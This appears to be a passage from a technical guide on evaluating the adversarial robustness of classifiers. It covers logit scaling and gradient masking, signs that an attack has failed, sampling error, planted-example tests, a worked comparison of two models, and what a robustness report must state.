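*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) deliberately multiplies the logits by a new random positive number at every query, so the confidence fluctuates but the decision stays the same. An attacker who compares confidence between queries then mistakes some random changes for progress. The input margins do not change, and an attack that uses only the predicted label works as before. If the system returns all the class probabilities, an attacker can also cancel the random factor. Differences between log probabilities are the original logit gaps multiplied by that factor, and the DLR loss divides one gap by another, which removes it. This works if there are at least three classes and the probabilities are given to enough decimal places.

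### Calibration and masking

Changing the temperature is a legitimate way to make confidence match how often a classifier is right, and it doesn't change robustness. It is a mistake, however, to run an attack through the rescaled softmax and report the attack's failure as robustness. The evaluator can instead attack a copy at a different temperature, or attack its logits, and then test the perturbed inputs on the deployed classifier. Both versions have the same decision boundary, so every error carries over, except in near-ties that rounding can affect.

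Unlike some other calibration methods, Platt scaling can treat classes differently and so change decisions. When Raina and colleagues applied it to the underconfident text model, apparent accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose to 74.7 per cent.

The training temperature can affect real robustness because it changes the model's weights. Raina and colleagues trained a model with gradient normalisation at a temperature of 200 and calibrated it before the attack. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 35.2 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for a calibrated model trained at a temperature of 1, though its clean accuracy was 1 point lower. Because both models were calibrated, overconfidence at test time is unlikely to explain the gain.

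Correcting the scale also does not fix gradients that point in an unhelpful direction for other reasons. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM at a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71 per cent on clean images, 88.5 per cent under FGSM at that budget, and zero under PGD. In networks like this one, the loss along the gradient's direction rose sharply close to the image and then fell again.

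### What changes with the scale

The table shows how multiplying all logits by 10 affects the main measures. Unless otherwise noted, the values are for the two-class example at (1, 0.5), in exact arithmetic. Hypervolume is the average over all ℓ2 budgets up to 1.

| Measure | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 | Changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.993 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | Yes |
| Logit margin | 5 | 50 | Yes |
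| Boundary thickness | 0.39 | 0.039 | Yes |
| Adversarial hypervolume | 0.73 | 0.97 | Yes |
| ℓ2 input margin | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logit margin divided by its Lipschitz constant | 5/5 = 1 | 50/50 = 1 | No |
| Ranking of inputs by logit margin | – | Same order | No |
| DLR loss for logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, prove that FAB also returns the same perturbation when the logits are multiplied by any positive constant. This is because FAB uses the logits only in a ratio, the difference between two logits divided by the size of that difference's gradient.

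Ranking inputs by confidence is less reliable than ranking them by logit margin when there are more than two classes. An input with logits (1, 0, −10) has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits (1.3, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.65. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives the second input the higher confidence.

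## Running the evaluation and resolving disagreements

Extreme logits are only one reason an attack can fail without warning. An evaluator comparing two classifiers therefore has to test the attacks too, and should do so before other measurements depend on the results.

### The order of work

| Step | Decision it informs | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the norm and budgets | Which errors count against a classifier | Never |
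| 2. Choose the test inputs | How small a difference the comparison can detect | Never |
| 3. Run a strong set of attacks and check that they work | Which classifier is more robust at the stated budgets | Never, although a short run may be enough to reject a clearly weaker candidate |
| 4. Estimate input margins | Whether the ranking holds at other budgets | If only one budget matters and the attacks pass their checks |
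| 5. Map selected inputs | Why two measurements disagree | If they agree |
| 6. Compute a confidence score | Which inputs need further testing or human review | If nobody will act on the score |
| 7. Add certificates | Whether a stronger attack could overturn the result | If no method gives a useful radius for these networks |

The norm and budgets are part of a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a malware detector, for example, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defender can't count on keeping the method secret.

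An evaluator should fix several budgets before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most favorable one afterwards. Testing several budgets matters more under some norms than others. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that swapped ranks when the ℓ∞ budget rose above its usual value, whereas under ℓ2 most of their CIFAR-10 networks changed rank substantially as the budget varied.

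No single attack is strongest everywhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined parts of existing attacks into 576 attacks and ran them on seven data sets. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the network was adversarially trained. A good set of attacks therefore includes ones that work differently. Carlini and colleagues point out that BIM and PGD are almost the same apart from PGD's random start, so running both adds little.

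Evaluators should combine the results of different attacks input by input. Suppose two attacks each leave 600 of 1,000 inputs correctly classified, but only 450 inputs stay correct under both. The accuracy under attack is 45 per cent, whereas reporting either attack alone would give 60 per cent.

An attack's measured performance also depends on the software library that implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that APGD's AttackBench score was 90.9 per cent with the AdvLib library and 26 per cent with ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

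Maps and other pictures of an attack's progress help explain a result, but they are a poor basis for ranking classifiers. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with adversarial budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack. Networks with substantially different accuracy under attack had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the decision changed, but that number already reflects whether the attack succeeded.

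A confidence score is useful mainly within one network, where a low logit margin can flag fragile inputs if the network is margin-consistent. Certification is the only step that gives a lower bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them.

### Sampling error

If a share p of n randomly chosen inputs survives the attack, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

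p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

A measured accuracy of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±9.6 points with 100 inputs, ±3.0 with 1,000 and ±1.0 with 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs.

Testing both classifiers on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise without extra work. Some images are hard for almost any network, and if each classifier is tested on a separate sample, one may get more of these images by chance. Suppose two classifiers have accuracies of 60 and 57 per cent, each on a separate sample of 1,000 inputs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 3 ± 4.3 points, which includes zero, so the classifiers could be equally robust.

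Now suppose that both classifiers face the same 1,000 inputs, with these results under attack:

| | Second classifier correct | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier correct | 540 | 60 |
| First classifier wrong | 30 | 370 |

The accuracies are still 60 and 57 per cent, but the 910 inputs on which the classifiers agree do not affect the difference. If only the first classifier is correct on b of the n inputs and only the second is correct on c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With b = 60 and c = 30, the interval is 3 ± 1.9 points, which is enough to conclude that the first classifier does better against these attacks.

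The inputs should be a random sample from the test set, including those that a classifier gets wrong without an attack. For each network, Durgule recorded attack paths on 3,000 images that the network classified correctly. This selection makes sense for studying how attacks proceed, but it is unsuitable for comparing accuracies because each network has its own set of images.

Margins also have sampling error. With 1,000 measured margins sorted in ascending order, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 469th value to the 532nd.

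None of these intervals accounts for adversarial examples that the attack missed. The reduced attack in the section on accuracy under attack overstated one network's accuracy by 8.7 points, which is far more than the sampling error on 10,000 images and would not shrink with a larger sample.

### Signs that an attack has failed

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the classifier is robust or the search was too weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend several tests to distinguish these cases, and stress that passing all of them does not prove that an evaluation is sound.

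Attack success should approach 100 per cent as the budget grows without limit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, which is correct for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with one that the classifier assigns to another class. An attack that still fails at this budget has missed an adversarial example that exists.

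Gomes ran PGD without a limit on 11 published defences for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to zero for ten of them and to 4 per cent for the other, Adversarial Interpolation. At 8/255, Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5 per cent accuracy under PGD but only 39 per cent under AutoAttack. Feature Scatter had almost as large a gap, 67.5 against 39 per cent, although the unlimited attack succeeded on every image.

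The same results suggest a more sensitive test, which is to check whether accuracy stays nearly flat over a range of moderate budgets. If it does, that is a reason for suspicion, even if accuracy eventually reaches zero. When the PGD budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 for Feature Scatter, but by at least 26 points for each of the other nine defences.

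Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop lowering the classifier's accuracy. If doubling the number of steps produces more errors, the search had not finished, and the reported accuracy depends on where the evaluator stopped it. A real attacker who can compute 100 steps can usually compute 1,000. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tested a defence that kept 48 per cent accuracy under the 10-step PGD attack of its original evaluation but 0 per cent under 100 steps. By contrast, when Scionis and colleagues tripled the number of queries, accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on any of their 13 test networks.

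A search can also stop improving because it is stuck, so this test cannot detect a saturated softmax.

Finally, a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient attack, since gradients give the attacker extra information. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison for each input, because an average may hide a few inputs that only the gradient-free attack can break.

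Small differences between averages are weak evidence. In Gomes's tests, a network trained with PGD at 16/255 had 38 per cent accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 36 per cent under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The SPSA accuracies are all whole percentages and the others are multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of about 100 images for SPSA and about 200 for the others. With samples that small, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

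Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples. Another of Gomes's networks, trained with clipped gradients, had 41 per cent accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, but 11.5 per cent under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

### Finding the cause

Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into six automatic indicators and suggest checking them in this order:

1. Before the attack, check about ten inputs for gradients that are zero or impossible to compute. If there are any, attack the logits or substitute a differentiable function for the layer that causes the problem.
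2. On the same inputs, check whether tiny random changes make the loss jump. If they do, average the loss over many random changes at each step.
3. Run the attack on the full sample.
4. Check whether it passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point. If so, keep the best point found.
5. Check whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps. If so, use more steps or a larger step size.
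6. If the attack used a substitute for the real classifier, check whether its perturbations fool the substitute but not the original. If so, build a closer substitute.
7. If the attack still fails, run it without a budget on about ten inputs. If that fails too, change the loss.

The first check catches defensive distillation, the defence from the previous section that saturates the softmax. On 100 images, a distilled network had 99 per cent accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0 per cent with the DLR loss.

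The unlimited attack is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six more recent networks, and it failed on at least two of the ten inputs for each, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But on two of these networks, one by Carmon and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, Gomes's unlimited PGD attack succeeded on every image. For the same two networks, AutoAttack gave accuracies at 8/255 close to those Pintor and colleagues had measured. Occasional failures at an unlimited budget therefore don't necessarily mean that the measured accuracy at 8/255 is far too high.

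Unlike the other five, the sixth network, by Stutz and colleagues, withstood the unlimited attack on all ten inputs, and its measured accuracy at 8/255 was 90 per cent. Scionis and colleagues list a network by Stutz with zero accuracy at that budget. If it is the same network, the unlimited attack's failure was a correct warning that the 90 per cent figure was too high.

Ten inputs is also a small sample. If an unlimited attack would fail on 10 per cent of all inputs, a sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance of containing none of those inputs.

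### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by modifying the classifier:

1. Take a test input and draw random points around it, some well inside the budget and others exactly on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Train a new last layer to give the edge points one label, and the input and inner points another.
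3. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the input. If it doesn't, skip this input.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.
5. Try a similar number of random perturbations. If these succeed as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

The researchers also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original logits. An attack that fails because of extreme logits should therefore also fail with the new layer.

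The researchers applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers broke the other two. Failing the test shows that the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but the classifier may still be robust. Passing is weaker evidence, because the adversarial examples of the original network may be harder to find than the planted ones.

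### Two models that disagree

Suppose an evaluator tests two image classifiers on the same 1,000 inputs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If a model misclassifies an input without an attack, the evaluator records a margin of zero for that model on that input.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy under a cross-entropy attack | 62% | 52% |
| Accuracy under the full set of attacks | 31% | 50% |
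| Median input margin | 5/255 | 8/255 |

Confidence and the cross-entropy attack favour Model A, while the full set of attacks and the margins favour Model B.

Model A's median margin of 5/255 rules out an accuracy of 62 per cent at 8/255. Measured margins are upper bounds on the true margins, so at least half of the inputs are either misclassified without any perturbation or have an adversarial example within 5/255, and accuracy at 8/255 cannot be above 50 per cent. Model B's figures are consistent, since a median margin of 8/255 implies an accuracy of about 50 per cent at that budget.

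The cross-entropy attack missed 310 inputs on Model A that other attacks broke, compared with 20 on Model B. Model A's mean confidence of 0.98 suggests that its softmax is saturated, but does not prove it. With two classes, a logit margin of 3.9 gives a confidence of 0.98 and leaves a usable gradient. The same mean could also come from 90 per cent of inputs having a confidence that rounds to 1 and 10 per cent having a confidence of 0.8.

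The evaluator should count the inputs with zero gradient, then repeat the cross-entropy attack with the logits divided by 10 and by 100 and test the perturbed inputs on the original model. If this lowers Model A's accuracy from 62 to 33 per cent and leaves Model B's at 52, the scale of the logits explains nearly all of the disagreement. If Model A's accuracy stays near 62 per cent, the next causes to check are a layer without useful gradients and randomness in the model.

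If attacks on the logit margin found most of the other errors and the gradient-free attack added few, the gradients of the logits are usable. If the gradient-free attack found most of them, something else is masking the gradients, and Model A's true accuracy may be well below 31 per cent.

Model B's 50 per cent is also only an upper bound. A stronger attack would reverse the ranking only if it broke at least 191 more inputs on Model B than on Model A. The evaluator should run every additional attack on both models, because running it only on the model with a suspicious result makes the other look better by comparison. The planted-example test would show whether the attacks work on Model B. A certified accuracy above 31 per cent for Model B would settle the ranking on these inputs.

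Sampling error is too small to matter here. Even if the two models had been tested on separate samples, the difference would be 19 ± 4.2 points.

The ranking could still differ at smaller budgets. At 5/255, Model A's accuracy is about 50 per cent and Model B's is at least that high. If Model A's clean accuracy is 94 per cent and Model B's is 84 per cent, the two accuracy curves cross at or below 5/255, and Model A would be the better choice against very small perturbations.

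If the other checks find nothing wrong, the evaluator could conclude:

> Model B is more robust than Model A against the attacks tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 50 per cent of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 31 per cent for Model A. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and neither model has a robustness certificate. Model A's accuracy of 62 per cent under the cross-entropy attack is not a valid measure of its robustness, because the scale of its logits made that attack fail. The models' mean confidences do not affect this ranking.

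### What a report must state

- The norm, the budgets, the valid range of inputs and what the attacker knows.
- The exact saved weights and preprocessing of each classifier, and its clean accuracy.
- The number of test inputs, how the evaluator chose them and whether every classifier faced the same ones.
- Every attack, with its library and version, loss, number of steps, step size and restarts, and any changes made for a particular classifier.
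- Accuracy at each budget, counting an input as a failure if any attack succeeded, with a 95 per cent interval.
- The median and a low percentile of the input margins, if measured, and how misclassified inputs count.
- The results with an unlimited budget, with twice as many steps and with a gradient-free attack.
- The temperature behind any confidence score.
- The certified accuracy and the method of proof, or a statement that no lower bound is available.
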